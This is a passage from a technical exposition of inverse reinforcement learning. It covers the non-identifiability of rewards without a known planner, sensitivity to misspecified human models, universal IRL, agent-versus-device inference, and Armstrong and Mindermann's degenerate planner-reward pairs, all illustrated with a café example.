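Bellot and colleagues also relax their assumptions. In the example, the lowest possible value of B's expected success rate minus A's is −0.4. This lower limit falls to −0.55 if the system's beliefs about the original environment may be off by up to 0.1. It is −0.64 if the system pursues its own idea of health, which the observer cannot see, and this agrees with the recorded measure in at least 90% of the cases recorded as cured. If the observer knows nothing about how that idea relates to the recorded measure, the limit is −1, the lowest value possible, and the behaviour provides no information about what the system will do. An IRL observer is in the same position unless it assumes some link between behaviour and values.

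### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann call this link a planner, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all of the agent's skill and biases, and can also contain its false beliefs. "Choose the best policy" is one planner, and the exponential rule for noisy agents is another. A planner p and a reward function R fit the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

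If the observer knows nothing about the planner, it learns nothing about the rewards. Armstrong and Mindermann prove this in their Theorem 1: for every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. The proof takes one step. Let p be the planner that ignores its input and always returns π. Then p(R) = π, whatever R is. (This planner belongs to one of three "degenerate" planner-reward pairs, which Armstrong and Mindermann use to argue that a preference for simple explanations does not solve the problem either.)

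The ambiguity doesn't depend on this one planner. Suppose the person in the café example is either a café-lover or a homebody. A planner assigns one of four policies to each of these two reward functions, so there are 4 × 4 = 16 planners. Four of them assign the observed policy to a café-lover, and four assign it to a homebody. An observer who considers all 16 equally likely therefore gives the behaviour a likelihood of 1/4 under both hypotheses, and its posterior is the same as its prior. In the earlier Bayesian example, two observations raised the probability of a café-lover from 0.5 to 0.94 only because the observer had assumed the exponential rule.

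An observer in this position might at least look for a policy that is tolerable whatever the person wants. There is a limit to how well this can work. Armstrong and Mindermann take it from a 2017 paper by Everitt and colleagues about agents that see a corrupted version of their own reward. For any policy π and starting state s,

the largest regret(π, R, s) over all R ≥ ½ × the largest regret(π′, R, s) over all R and all π′

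Whatever policy π the observer follows, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible. To see why, let M be the largest regret that any policy can have under any reward function, and let R be a reward function under which some policy has regret M. Then M is the difference between the best and the worst that a policy can do under R. Suppose the true reward function is either R or −R. Because π loses under −R whatever it gains under R, its regrets in the two cases add up to M, so at least one of them must be M/2 or more.

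If rewards in the café example can range from −1 to 1, the largest possible regret is 10 − (−10) = 20, so every policy risks a regret of at least 10. A policy that never randomises risks the full 20, because the true reward function might give −1 to every action the policy prescribes and 1 to every other action.

Watching the person in more environments doesn't help. In the previous section, seeing them before and during the roadworks was enough to identify their rewards up to a constant, but only because the observer knew that the same exponential rule related their values to their choices both times. Without that knowledge, the observer can treat the two environments as one larger environment, in which the presence of roadworks is part of the state. The person's behaviour in both is then a single policy, and Theorem 1 applies to it as before.

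The theorem allows any function to be a planner, but people are not arbitrary functions, so it does not rule out IRL working in practice. Practical methods assume that the planner belongs to a much smaller set, and the quality of their results depends on how accurate that assumption is.

### Treating mistakes as noise

The smallest useful set contains only the exponential rule, which researchers have used in various versions since the 2000s. It models random mistakes well but systematic ones badly.

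Suppose the forgetful café-lover, who remembers to leave home only half the time, stays at the café with the usual probability of 0.87 once there. An observer who assumes the exponential rule concludes that this person values leaving home and staying home equally. If the observer also assumes, correctly, that moving earns nothing, its equations give a reward of 1 for staying at the café and 0.9 for staying at home, because it has mistaken forgetfulness for a fondness for home. If the café then moves to two steps away, going there is worth 0.9² × 10 = 8.1, while staying at home appears to be worth 9. The observer therefore keeps the person at home, and they lose the whole 8.1.

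How forgetful the person is makes a great difference. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) proves that an observer who assumes the exponential rule finds a reward function with the right optimal policies exactly when the real agent takes every action at least occasionally and takes the best actions more often than any others. A person who remembers 60% of the time meets both conditions, but one who remembers 40% of the time does not. Meeting them guarantees only that the observer finds the best policy in the environment where it watched the agent. To rank all policies correctly, the observer can be wrong only about how noisy the agent is. Skalse and Abate also find that an observer who assumes the agent never slips has no margin for error.

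*Human irrationality* (2021) tests how well an observer can infer rewards from biased agents, using simulations of random environments and of driving. The observer used either the correct model of each agent's bias or the exponential rule. Using the wrong model made the inferences far less accurate than the biases themselves did, and some biases made the rewards easier to infer. In one example, a short-sighted agent walks to a nearby reward because it cannot see a better one farther away. An observer using the exponential rule concludes that the nearby reward is nearly as good as the distant one.

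### Modelling particular biases

An observer can include an agent's biases in its model of the agent. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) was an influential early attempt to do this, and allowed for false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting. A hyperbolic discounter may divide the value of a reward d days away by 1 + d. They then prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, which they value at only $55. But they also prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, because they value these at $3.44 and $3.23. On the 30th day they switch to preferring the $100, because it is now available immediately.

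Evans and colleagues distinguish naive agents, who don't foresee such changes of mind, from sophisticated ones, who do. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest path to a vegetarian café. It leads past a doughnut shop, and when she gets close she gives in and eats there. Beth, who is sophisticated, takes a longer path to avoid the temptation. The observer considers many possible agents, each with its own beliefs, utilities, discount rate, level of noise and degree of foresight, and uses Bayes' rule to weigh them by how likely each would be to take the observed path.

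The observer concludes from Alice's path that she is either very noisy or naive. If she is naive, she must value the vegetarian café more than the doughnut shop, but not by enough to have resisted the doughnuts. If a nearby noodle shop is closed, Beth's path has another explanation, which is that she may have been heading there without knowing it was closed. In a third case, an agent eats doughnuts twice and at the vegetarian café once. The observer assigns a probability of 0.59 that this agent prefers the vegetarian café. An observer whose model leaves out hyperbolic discounting concludes that the agent prefers doughnuts and treats the café meal as noise.

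The figure of 0.59 depends on the prior and rises if the observer initially considers very noisy agents less likely. To check whether the conclusions were reasonable, Evans and colleagues showed Alice's and Beth's paths to 120 people, who had already seen the agent choose the vegetarian café twice. The participants gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the agent gave in to temptation or avoided it. So in simple cases, the method's conclusions are much like people's. The experiment could not test whether either the method or the participants were right, because Alice and Beth are made up.

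Later theory is less encouraging about hyperbolic discounters. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, prove that IRL generally cannot infer enough about such an agent's rewards to identify its correct optimal policy, even when the observer knows exactly which bias the agent has.

### Learning the planner from data

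Psychologists have described hundreds of biases, but nobody has a complete list, so Shah and colleagues tried in 2019 to learn the planner from data. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) reports that Shah's group learned the planner and the reward function in two separate steps and concluded that the approach faces significant practical difficulties.

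Theorem 1 still applies when the planner is learned, so any method that learns the planner needs information beyond the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann mention two assumptions that such work relied on. One is that the planner is close to the exponential rule. The other is that the observer has examples in which it knows both the reward function and the behaviour, so it can learn how the first leads to the second. These examples can rule out a planner that ignores the reward function, because they show the agent acting differently under different reward functions. The observer must then assume that the agent plans in the same way when pursuing its own unknown values, which may be false of someone who plays chess carefully but chooses lunch on impulse.

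The problem remains largely open. In their 2026 survey, Rawat and Rust find relatively little work on inferring the rewards of agents with limited rationality, or on telling whether such agents do badly because they plan badly or because they hold false beliefs.

### How much harm a slightly wrong model does

No model of human planning will ever be exactly right, so it matters a great deal whether a nearly correct model gives nearly correct values. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) constructed small biases that lead to arbitrarily large errors in the inferred rewards. They also identified conditions under which the error in the rewards is at most proportional to the error in the model, and supported their analysis with simulated and human data.

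In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that those conditions usually hold. One condition is that a single reward function fits the data best, which the ambiguities described in the previous section normally prevent. Skalse and Abate measure the error in a reward function on a scale from 0, when it ranks all policies in the right order, to 1, when it reverses the order. They prove that an observer with even a slightly wrong discount factor cannot guarantee an error below 0.5. The same is true if the observer has the transition probabilities slightly wrong, as it will whenever it assumes that the agent's beliefs about them are accurate when they are slightly off. Both results apply to perfectly rational agents and to the standard models of noisy ones.

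In the café example, suppose that the noisily rational café-lover has a discount factor of 0.9 and the observer believes it is 0.89. If the observer correctly assumes that moving earns no reward, it infers a reward of 1.005 for staying at the café and −0.005 for staying at home. The true values are 1 and 0, so the small mistake about the discount factor barely affects the inferred rewards.

But the observer cannot tell from behaviour that moving earns nothing. Any table that differs from this one by potential shaping fits just as well, including one that gives the café a potential of 500:

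| Action | Inferred reward if moving earns nothing | Same, with a potential of 500 at the café |
|---|---|---|
| Stay at home | −0.005 | −0.005 |
| Move to the café | 0 | 445 |
| Stay at the café | 1.005 | −53.995 |
| Move home | 0 | −500 |

At a discount factor of 0.89, the two columns lead to the same behaviour. At the true value of 0.9, the shaping terms no longer cancel, and the error of 0.01 multiplied by 500 acts as a penalty of 5 for every step that ends at the café. Under the rewards in the last column, going to the café and staying there is then worth about −41, while staying at home is worth about −0.05. An observer that learned the true discount factor and replanned with those rewards would keep the person at home, or send them home if they were already at the café. The person's regret would be 9 or 10, the most possible under their true rewards.

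These are therefore worst-case results, and they depend on ambiguities that existed before the observer made any mistake. An observer with good reason to rule out enormous potentials would be much safer.

Skalse and Abate also show that small errors in the observed policy can lead to large errors in the inferred rewards, under any model in which behaviour changes smoothly with rewards. This affects every observer that has to estimate a policy from a limited number of actions. One source of the problem is agents with weak preferences. If a café-lover and a homebody each earn only 0.01 per step in their favourite place, the café-lover leaves home with probability 0.502 and the homebody with probability 0.495. A tiny error in the estimated policy is enough for an observer to mistake one for the other, although their preferences are opposite. The measured error in the rewards is then very large,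 because the scale brings all reward functions to a common size before comparing them. But the actual rewards are so small that neither agent could lose more than about 0.1 from the mistake.

Some of the observer's mistakes about the agent do little or no harm. Villin and colleagues consider an observer who misjudges how random the agent is. This has the same effect as multiplying all the agent's rewards by a constant, and the resulting loss grows at most with the square of the relative error, so halving the error cuts the upper limit on the loss to a quarter. But misjudging which options the agent was choosing among can be catastrophic, according to Skalse and Abate's account of a 2020 result by Freedman and colleagues. If someone buys tea because the coffee machine is broken, the purchase reveals little about their taste in drinks, but an observer who doesn't know about the machine will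 take it as a sign that they prefer tea to coffee.

Restricting the reward functions that the observer considers can remove the worst cases, as long as the true reward function is still included. Skalse and Abate (2022) also consider an observer with a prior. If the true reward function is probably sparse, meaning zero almost everywhere, and the observer prefers sparse reward functions whenever they fit, then its model of the agent only has to be good enough to distinguish sparse reward functions from one another. Whether this helps in practice depends on whether the agent's values really are sparse, which the observer has to know from something other than the agent's behaviour.

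## Putting a universal prior on goals

The universal prior assumes much less about an agent's values than a preference for sparse reward functions does. It gives some weight to every computable reward function, and more to those with shorter programs. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) calls the resulting method universal IRL and describes it as "inverting" AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI starts with the universal prior over environments and reward functions and works out what to do. An observer using universal IRL sees what an agent does and infers which goals would have led to that behaviour.

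Orseau and colleagues represent a goal by a utility function u, which gives the history so far a score between 0 and 1 at every step. The agent tries to maximise the discounted sum of these scores. The observer gives u a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ(u)), where ℓ(u) is the length in bits of the program that computes it. It then solves the planning problem for u, to find out which actions would be best at each step. It assumes that the agent picks one of the best actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Multiplying these probabilities over all the observed steps gives the likelihood, written π_u(actions). Bayes' rule then gives the posterior:

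M_g = the sum of 2^(−ℓ(u)) × π_u(actions) over all utility functions u

P(u | actions) = 2^(−ℓ(u)) × π_u(actions) / M_g

The observer doesn't know ε, so it averages the likelihood over every value from 0 to 1. The average has a simple form. If there are k actions, exactly one of them is best at each step, and the agent takes the best action on T⁺ of its T steps, then

π_u(actions) = (1 / (k − 1))^(T − T⁺) / ((T + 1) × C(T, T⁺))

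where C(T, T⁺) is the number of ways to choose T⁺ steps out of T. With four actions, ten steps that are all best for a goal have a likelihood of 1/11. If one of the ten is a mistake, the likelihood falls to 1/330.

When there are only two actions, giving every value of ε the same weight can leave the observer unable to tell opposite goals apart. Suppose the person in the café example always moves when at home and stays when at the café. These actions are always right for a café-lover and always wrong for a homebody, but the formula gives both goals a likelihood of 1/(T + 1), because an ε of 1 describes someone who always does the opposite of what they want. Restricting ε to values below 1/2 solves this, and ten observations then favour the café-lover by 2,047 to 1. With four actions the problem is much milder, because there are three ways to be wrong. Even with every value of ε allowed, ten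 steps that are all right for one goal and all wrong for another favour the first by 3^10, or 59,049, to 1.

### Agent or device?

Universal IRL assumes that the observed system has a goal. Orseau and colleagues wanted to test that assumption. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its mechanism and by its beliefs and desires. Saying that a falling stone "wants" to reach the ground does not explain why it follows a parabola, whereas Newton's laws do. For the network that chooses moves in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a mechanical description would be a huge list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is short. A thermostat falls in between, since the mechanical rule "start heating if it is too cold" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature near the setting".

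To make this precise, they define a device as a rule d that maps the history so far directly to probabilities for the next output, without mentioning a goal. The observer combines all devices into one mixture, as it did with goals:

M_d = the sum of w(d) × d(actions) over all devices d

Here w(d) is the prior weight of the device and d(actions) is the probability it gives to the observed actions. With the universal prior, w(d) is 2^(−ℓ(d)). If the observer initially considers agents and devices equally likely, the probability that the system is an agent is

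P(agent | actions) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

Orseau and colleagues tested this on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They used a small, hand-made set of hypotheses instead of the universal prior. The four possible goals, one for each balloon, had equal weights. The devices could react only to the kind of cell in front of them and to their own last action, which makes 24 possible contexts. If a context comes up six times and the triangle responds the same way each time, the device mixture gives those six responses a probability of 1/84. Random choices among four actions would give them a probability of 1/4,096.

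The scores below are negative log likelihoods, which are lower when a description makes the actions more probable. They use natural logarithms, so scoring 1 lower than another description multiplies the odds in a description's favour by about 2.7.

| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Over 200 million to 1 for a device |
| Going straight to a balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | About 940 to 1 for an agent |
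| Reaching a balloon in 66 steps when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | About 98,000 to 1 for an agent |
| Heading for one balloon, then switching to another | 64.49 | 30.30 | About 700 trillion to 1 for an agent |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | About 12 to 1 for a device |

Most of these results match what a person would say. The long detour still looks purposeful because the balloon was hard to reach, and few simple reactions would have led to it. Neither description fits the random path well. A model with random moves would score 100 × ln 4 = 138.6, better than either, but the observer had to choose between the two descriptions it was given.

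The result for switching goals depends on letting the agent change its goal partway, which Orseau and colleagues allowed for that test with a probability of 1/(t + 1) at step t. If the agent must keep one goal throughout, its score is 92.14, and the odds for the same path favour a device by about a trillion to 1. An observer can therefore mistake a purposeful agent for a mechanism if it ignores the ordinary possibility that such agents change goals.

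The tests also provide little evidence about how the universal prior would perform. Giving four goals equal weight is equivalent to assigning each a length of 2 bits. On the straight path to the balloon, the agent's lead of 6.85 is equivalent to 9.9 bits. If the shortest program for "reach this balloon" took 12 bits and the device scores stayed the same, the lead would disappear. The universal prior would change the device scores too, though, and no computer could calculate either mixture exactly.

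### When each description can imitate the other

With the universal prior on both sides, there is a limit to how strongly any behaviour can favour an agent over a device. One of the possible device programs is an interpreter that reads a utility function, plans, and acts as a nearly optimal agent would. If the interpreter is c bits long, every agent with a utility function of ℓ(u) bits is also a device of at most ℓ(u) + c bits. The device mixture therefore satisfies

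M_d ≥ 2^(−c) × M_g

and the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^c to 1, however long the observer watches. For an interpreter of 20 bits, the limit would be about a million to 1.

The translation also works in the other direction. For any device that doesn't act at random, we can write a utility function that gives 1 to each step on which the system does what the device would do and 0 to every other step. An agent with this utility function behaves just like the device, and its program is longer than the device's by only a fixed number of bits. Averaging over ε adds a penalty that grows only in proportion to the number of steps. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) give the example of a broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°, which an observer can describe as having the goal of doing so. They argue that calling any goal meaningful requires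 a further principle, and that the choice of principle is arbitrary. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) likewise finds that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent.

Orseau and colleagues consider replacing the universal prior over devices with a speed prior, which also penalises programs for taking a long time to run. Planning takes a lot of computation, so the speed prior penalises the interpreter heavily. The agent descriptions still aren't penalised for their planning, so almost everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest lowering the weight of each utility function from 2^(−ℓ(u)) to, for example, 2^(−2ℓ(u)). This restores some balance, but it also makes the observer favour simpler goals more strongly. A goal of 10 bits would normally start with odds of 16 to 1 over a goal of 14 bits, but after the adjustment the odds are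 256 to 1.

The observer's choice of description may not matter for predicting what a system will do next. Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, built a predictor that uses only devices. A language model writes short Python programs that could have produced the observed moves, and the predictor weighs them by Bayes' rule, allowing for occasional deviations. Jha and colleagues use Solomonoff's theory to justify preferring short programs. In a grid where people acted out ten simple scripts, the predictor anticipated the next move about as well as human observers did, and better than a rival method that inferred goals and beliefs. Its programs also predicted moves in new grids, though less accurately. People were still much better at predicting moves in some tasks with a clear goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner.

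An observer with such a program knows that someone waits for the green light and then crosses, but not where they want to go.

### What evidence can change

Suppose, then, that the observer has settled on an agent description and is comparing two goals, u and v. Their posterior odds are

P(u | actions) / P(v | actions) = 2^(ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) × π_u(actions) / π_v(actions)

The first factor comes from the prior and never changes. The second depends on the evidence.

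Let u be "end each step at the café", with a program of 10 bits, and let v be "end each step anywhere but home", with a program of 14 bits. (Real programs would be longer, but only the difference matters.) The prior odds are 2^4, or 16 to 1, in favour of the café. If home and the café are the only two places, both goals predict the same actions, so the second factor is always 1. After a million observations the odds are still 16 to 1, and if these are the only candidates, the observer is 94% sure that the person wants to be at the café. The observer in the first Bayesian example also reached 94%, but it did so by watching the person, whereas here the confidence comes entirely from the prior.

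Now suppose that a park opens, that the person can go from any of the three places to any other, and that people choose a wrong action a third of the time. Someone in the park who wants to be at the café should go there, so they stay in the park with probability 1/6. Someone who only wants to avoid home has two equally good options, so they stay with probability 1/3. Each further step the person spends in the park therefore doubles the odds of the longer goal. After four steps the odds are even, and after ten they are 64 to 1 in favour of avoiding home.

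In general, a goal whose program is n bits longer needs n observations of this strength to become as probable as the goal with the shorter program. The preference for short programs can therefore delay the right answer for a long time, for example by a thousand observations if the right goal takes a thousand extra bits. Enough evidence will overcome any finite difference in length if the two goals keep predicting different actions, but evidence cannot change their relative probability if they predict the same actions.

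None of this is specific to the universal prior. In *Revising Beliefs in Nonidentified Models*, Poirier (1998) studied statistical models in which different parameter values fit all possible data equally well. A Bayesian can still analyse such a model with a proper prior (one whose probabilities add up to 1), but for some quantities the posterior will be identical to the prior. Poirier calls this "no Bayesian free lunch".

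The economics paper *Estimation Under Ambiguity* argues that a mistake in the prior is more serious when more data cannot remove the prior's effect, so it makes sense to check how much depends on the prior. Its method takes a set of priors close to the preferred one and chooses the decision whose worst expected loss over the set is smallest. An observer might do the same with the universal priors of several programming languages, since a different language could reverse the odds between the goals "the café" and "anywhere but home".

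The observer doesn't need to know the person's goal if every goal that remains plausible calls for the same policy from the observer. This point comes up in a discussion of *IRL in General Environments*, a proposal for extending IRL beyond small, fully known environments. One participant notes that a Bayesian observer would never become certain of the utility function, even in the limit, and another asks why it would need to be if it were certain about the policy. Before the park opens, for example, helping the person get from home to the café is right under both goals. But suppose the café is about to close, and the observer can either pay to keep it open or take the person to the park for good. Someone who only wants to avoid home loses nothing by moving to the park, but someone who wants the café loses all of the 10 that staying there was worth.

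### Angels and general relativity

In the post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong compares the problem to choosing between general relativity and a theory in which invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts it will move. The two theories make the same predictions, so no experiment can favour one over the other. Occam's razor favours general relativity, since the angel theory has to include all of it and then add the angels.

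Armstrong points out that Occam's razor has two uses. One is to choose between theories that agree on the data so far but may disagree later, like the two goals before the park opened. The other is to choose between theories that will always agree. In physics, a wrong prior hardly matters for the second use, because an engineer who believes in the angels will put a satellite into the same orbit as one who doesn't.

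The second choice can matter a great deal for values, because an observer that acts on someone's behalf uses the inferred goal both to predict that person and to decide what to bring about. Two explanations of a person can predict exactly the same behaviour but contain different values, and a machine that maximises those values can act very differently depending on which explanation it uses.

One commenter on the post gives the example of someone who drinks coffee every morning. They may want the coffee, or they may wish they drank less but be unable to wake up without it. A machine should keep providing coffee if it accepts the first explanation, but help the person cut down if it accepts the second. Similarly, most people refuse heroin but would act as though they wanted it once they had tried it, so a machine could conclude that they want it now and are making a mistake by refusing. Each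 of these explanations can fit all the behaviour if paired with suitable assumptions about the person's mistakes.

Another commenter notes that the angels are not quite harmless either, because someone who cared about the welfare of angels might act differently depending on which theory they believed, even though both theories predict the same observations. The choice is harmless in physics because people generally care only about things on which the two theories agree. But a machine built to serve someone is supposed to serve their real preferences, and theories that predict the same behaviour can disagree about those.

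### A prior over goals needs a likelihood

A universal prior over utility functions isn't enough for a machine to learn human values from behaviour, because a utility function doesn't predict anything by itself. In Solomonoff's theory, each program outputs a sequence, which the observer can check against the sequence it sees. A program for a utility function outputs scores, which the observer never sees, so the observer can't apply Bayes' rule until someone specifies how probable each observation would be under each utility function.

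Ordinary Bayesian IRL always includes this step. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar et al., 2026), for example, starts from a prior over rewards and separately uses the exponential rule to model how rewards lead to actions. In the comments on Stuart Armstrong's *(C)IRL is not solely a learning process* (2016), the AI researcher Paul Christiano makes the general point that learning values requires specifying how the observations depend on the person's preferences, which he considers very difficult.

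An example from the same discussion shows how much the inference depends on the assumed reliability of people's reports. Jessica Taylor imagines a machine that initially assigns a 40% probability to a person liking heroin and assumes that people report their likes correctly 80% of the time. If the person says they like it, the probability rises to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or about 73%. With the same prior and the same statement, but an assumed reliability of 50%, the statement carries no information and the probability stays at 40%. If the assumed reliability is only 20%, the probability falls to about 14%.

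Armstrong gives a more extreme case in the comments. Someone orders a person at gunpoint to say that they are perfectly happy, and the person complies. An observer with a sensible model of people concludes that the person is lying, but one that assumes people are always rational and truthful has to conclude that the person enjoys being threatened.

Orseau and colleagues' definition of universal IRL includes a likelihood, so the objection doesn't apply to it. But the likelihood contains most of the assumptions about the agent. The observer has to know the agent's discount factor and either the environment or the agent's beliefs about it. It also has to assume that the agent is as likely to make a disastrous mistake as a trivial one, because ε is the same for both.

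The choice of likelihood even affects which goals the evidence can separate. The original café-lover and someone who also gets a reward of 0.8 for each step they stay at home have the same best policy, which is to go to the café and stay there. The rule with a fixed ε therefore gives the two goals the same likelihood whatever the observer sees. Under the exponential rule, the first person leaves home with probability 0.71 and the second with probability 0.52, because the second loses very little reward by staying at home. An observer that uses the exponential rule will eventually tell the two goals apart, but one that uses a fixed ε will always have to rely on the lengths of their programs.

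Even with a complete likelihood, the observer must be able to recognise an action. *IRL in General Environments* points out that IRL methods often don't specify how to turn raw data, such as a video, into a record of what the person did and could have done instead. In the café example, someone has already decided that "stay" and "move" are the actions and that scratching one's nose is not.

Engineers can supply all these pieces for a limited task. Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025), in *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, taught a robot arm household tasks, such as putting utensils upright in a pot in order of size, from one to three demonstrations. The robot represents each possible intention as a short Python program that turns a scene into goals and constraints. A planner then estimates how rational the demonstration would have been if that program were the true intention. Zandonati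 and colleagues note that many programs fit the same demonstration, so the search is "degenerate without a prior". To fill this gap, they use a model trained on images and text rather than program length. The model proposes the programs, and its knowledge of what people usually do with utensils takes the place of a prior. After one demonstration, the robot's success rate was 34 percentage points higher than that of similar systems without this kind of inference. After three, it was 28 points higher.

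*Finding Goals in the World Model* proposes a method closer to universal IRL. The observer would first learn a general model of the world, including findings from psychology and neuroscience, and use it to predict what a particular person would do in many hypothetical situations. It would then run IRL on these predictions, with a prior that favours simple utility functions. This would give the observer far more behaviour to work with than anyone could record, and would distinguish many goals that lead to the same behaviour in everyday life. The observer would still need an account of how the person's values lead to their choices.

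An observer that doesn't trust any particular account could put a prior on many pairs of a goal and a planner. But a set large enough to include the right pair also includes others that fit the behaviour equally well. In Taylor's example, someone who always eats apples may like them, or may dislike them and eat them irrationally. A universal prior then favours whichever explanation has the shorter program.

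## Whether the simplest explanation of behaviour reveals the true values

Suppose the observer puts the universal prior on planner-reward pairs, so that a pair whose shortest program has n bits gets a weight of 2^(−n). Suppose it also knows the agent's whole policy π, which specifies what the agent would do in every situation, including ones that never come up. All the pairs that fit π predict the same behaviour, so their relative probabilities depend only on their lengths. If one pair is 10 bits shorter than another, the observer will consider it 1,024 times as probable, and no further observation can change that.

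This would be welcome if the shortest pair were sensible, meaning that people would accept it as a fair account of what the agent wants and where it goes wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, an early version of their paper on Occam's razor, argue that complexity does not help to find such a pair, although Armstrong recalls in *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…* that he first thought it might. They prove that certain useless pairs are always among the shortest and argue, without a complete proof, that sensible pairs are much longer.

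### Three pairs that fit any policy

The useless pairs are called degenerate, and there is a recipe for building each of them from any policy π:

- The indifferent pair has a planner that ignores the reward function and always returns π. Its reward function is zero everywhere.
- The greedy pair has a planner that picks the action with the highest immediate reward in each state. Its reward function gives 1 to the action that π prescribes and 0 to every other action.
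- The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with a minus sign in front of both parts. Its planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward, and its reward function gives −1 to the action that π prescribes and 0 to every other action.

For the person who moves when at home and stays when at the café, the reward functions are:

| Pair | Stay at home | Move to the café | Stay at the café | Move home |
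|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible (plans ahead and likes the café) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Anti-greedy | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Each pair produces the same behaviour, but an observer that acts on the reward functions will treat the person very differently depending on the pair. The indifferent pair gives the observer no reason to prefer any policy to any other. The greedy pair does no harm at first, because the observer helps the person do what they already do. After the roadworks, pressing "move" at home still earns 1 at every step, so the observer keeps the person at home and they lose the 9 that was available. Under the greedy pair, every mistake also counts as a value. If a café-lover always forgets to leave home, the observer concludes that they want to stay there. With the anti-greedy pair, the observer does the opposite of whatever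 the person would do. It keeps them at home and takes them away from the café, which causes the maximum possible regret of 9 or 10.

### Why the degenerate pairs are always short

Let (p, R) be the shortest pair that fits π. Proposition 7 in Armstrong and Mindermann's paper amounts to the claim that

K(p, R) ≤ K(any of the three degenerate pairs) ≤ K(p, R) + c

where c is a constant that depends on the programming language and not on the policy. The left-hand inequality holds because (p, R) is the shortest pair. To prove the other one, start with the program for (p, R) and add an instruction to apply p to R, which gives a program for π. A few more lines turn this into a program for a degenerate pair. For the greedy pair, they amount to "pick the action with the highest reward" and "give 1 if the action is the one π prescribes, and 0 otherwise". The extra lines are the same whether π takes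 a hundred bits or a billion.

The proof assumes a language in which such lines are short, as they are in any ordinary language. The proposition holds whichever pair is shortest. If the sensible pair is shortest, the degenerate pairs are slightly longer.

### The opposite values are about as simple

Proposition 8 concerns every pair, sensible or not. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function and then does what p would do. If (p, R) fits π, so does (−p, −R), because the two minus signs cancel:

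(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

Adding or removing the minus signs takes a fixed number of bits, so the lengths of the two pairs differ by at most a constant. In the café example, the negated version of the sensible pair describes someone who hates staying at the café and plans as badly as possible. An observer that acted on this person's supposed values would never let them stay there.

Opposite values can also explain the same behaviour when the planning is ordinary. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is playing very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want the money and think from the cards that Bob will probably lose, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and think from his manner that he will. In this game the two reward functions are exact negatives of each other, and the programs for the two ways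 of playing are almost the same length.

The harm from the near-tie depends on how the observer acts on it. If two minus signs add 2 bits, the prior favours a pair over its negation by 4 to 1. An observer that weighed only these two would maximise 0.8R − 0.2R = 0.6R, which leads to the same policy as R. So a small advantage is enough for the observer to pursue the true reward function rather than its opposite, provided that the prior favours the true one. Proposition 8 limits the difference in complexity between the two pairs but doesn't show which is simpler.

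### Is the sensible pair longer?

Neither proposition rules out that the sensible pair is the shortest of all. Armstrong and Mindermann's Conjecture 9 is that, for a human policy and a reasonable programming language, the complexity of a sensible pair is well above the minimum. They give three informal arguments for this.

There are three arguments that the simplest explanation of behaviour may not reveal a person's true values. The first is that human values and human irrationality are both very complicated. The second is that a sensible pair of values and planning method contains more information than the policy, because it determines both what a person does in each situation and how far this falls short of what would be best for them. For example, paying more for better chocolate is not a mistake, but paying more because of an irrelevant number seen beforehand is (psychologists call this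 anchoring). The degenerate pairs contain almost no information of this kind, because they treat either no action or every action as a mistake. The third is that philosophers and economists have tried for many years to separate people's preferences from their errors, and have not succeeded.

The early version of the paper makes the argument about information more exact. It defines a function B, which measures how much immediate reward the agent gives up in each state s:

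B(s) = R(s, π(s)) − the largest R(s, a) over all actions a

For the indifferent and greedy pairs, B is 0 everywhere, and for the anti-greedy pair it is −1 everywhere. If a café-goer also gets 0.8 for each step they stay at home, B is 0 at the café and −0.8 at home, because leaving home means giving up 0.8 now for more later. So B reflects planning ahead as well as bias. For a real person, B would have a value for every situation they could face, with no obvious pattern.

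Adding at most c bits to a program for the sensible pair is enough to make it produce both π and B. Suppose that specifying π and B together takes over 5c bits more than specifying π alone. Then the sensible pair takes more than K(π) + 4c bits, while each degenerate pair takes at most K(π) + 4c. This proof is correct, but the dispute is almost entirely about its assumption about B.

A reviewer of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper similarly called the assumption strong and unjustified, and pointed out that c might be large because the same constant has to cover several different conversions. The reviewer found their response convincing and raised the paper's score. The version published in 2018 presents the claim as a conjecture.

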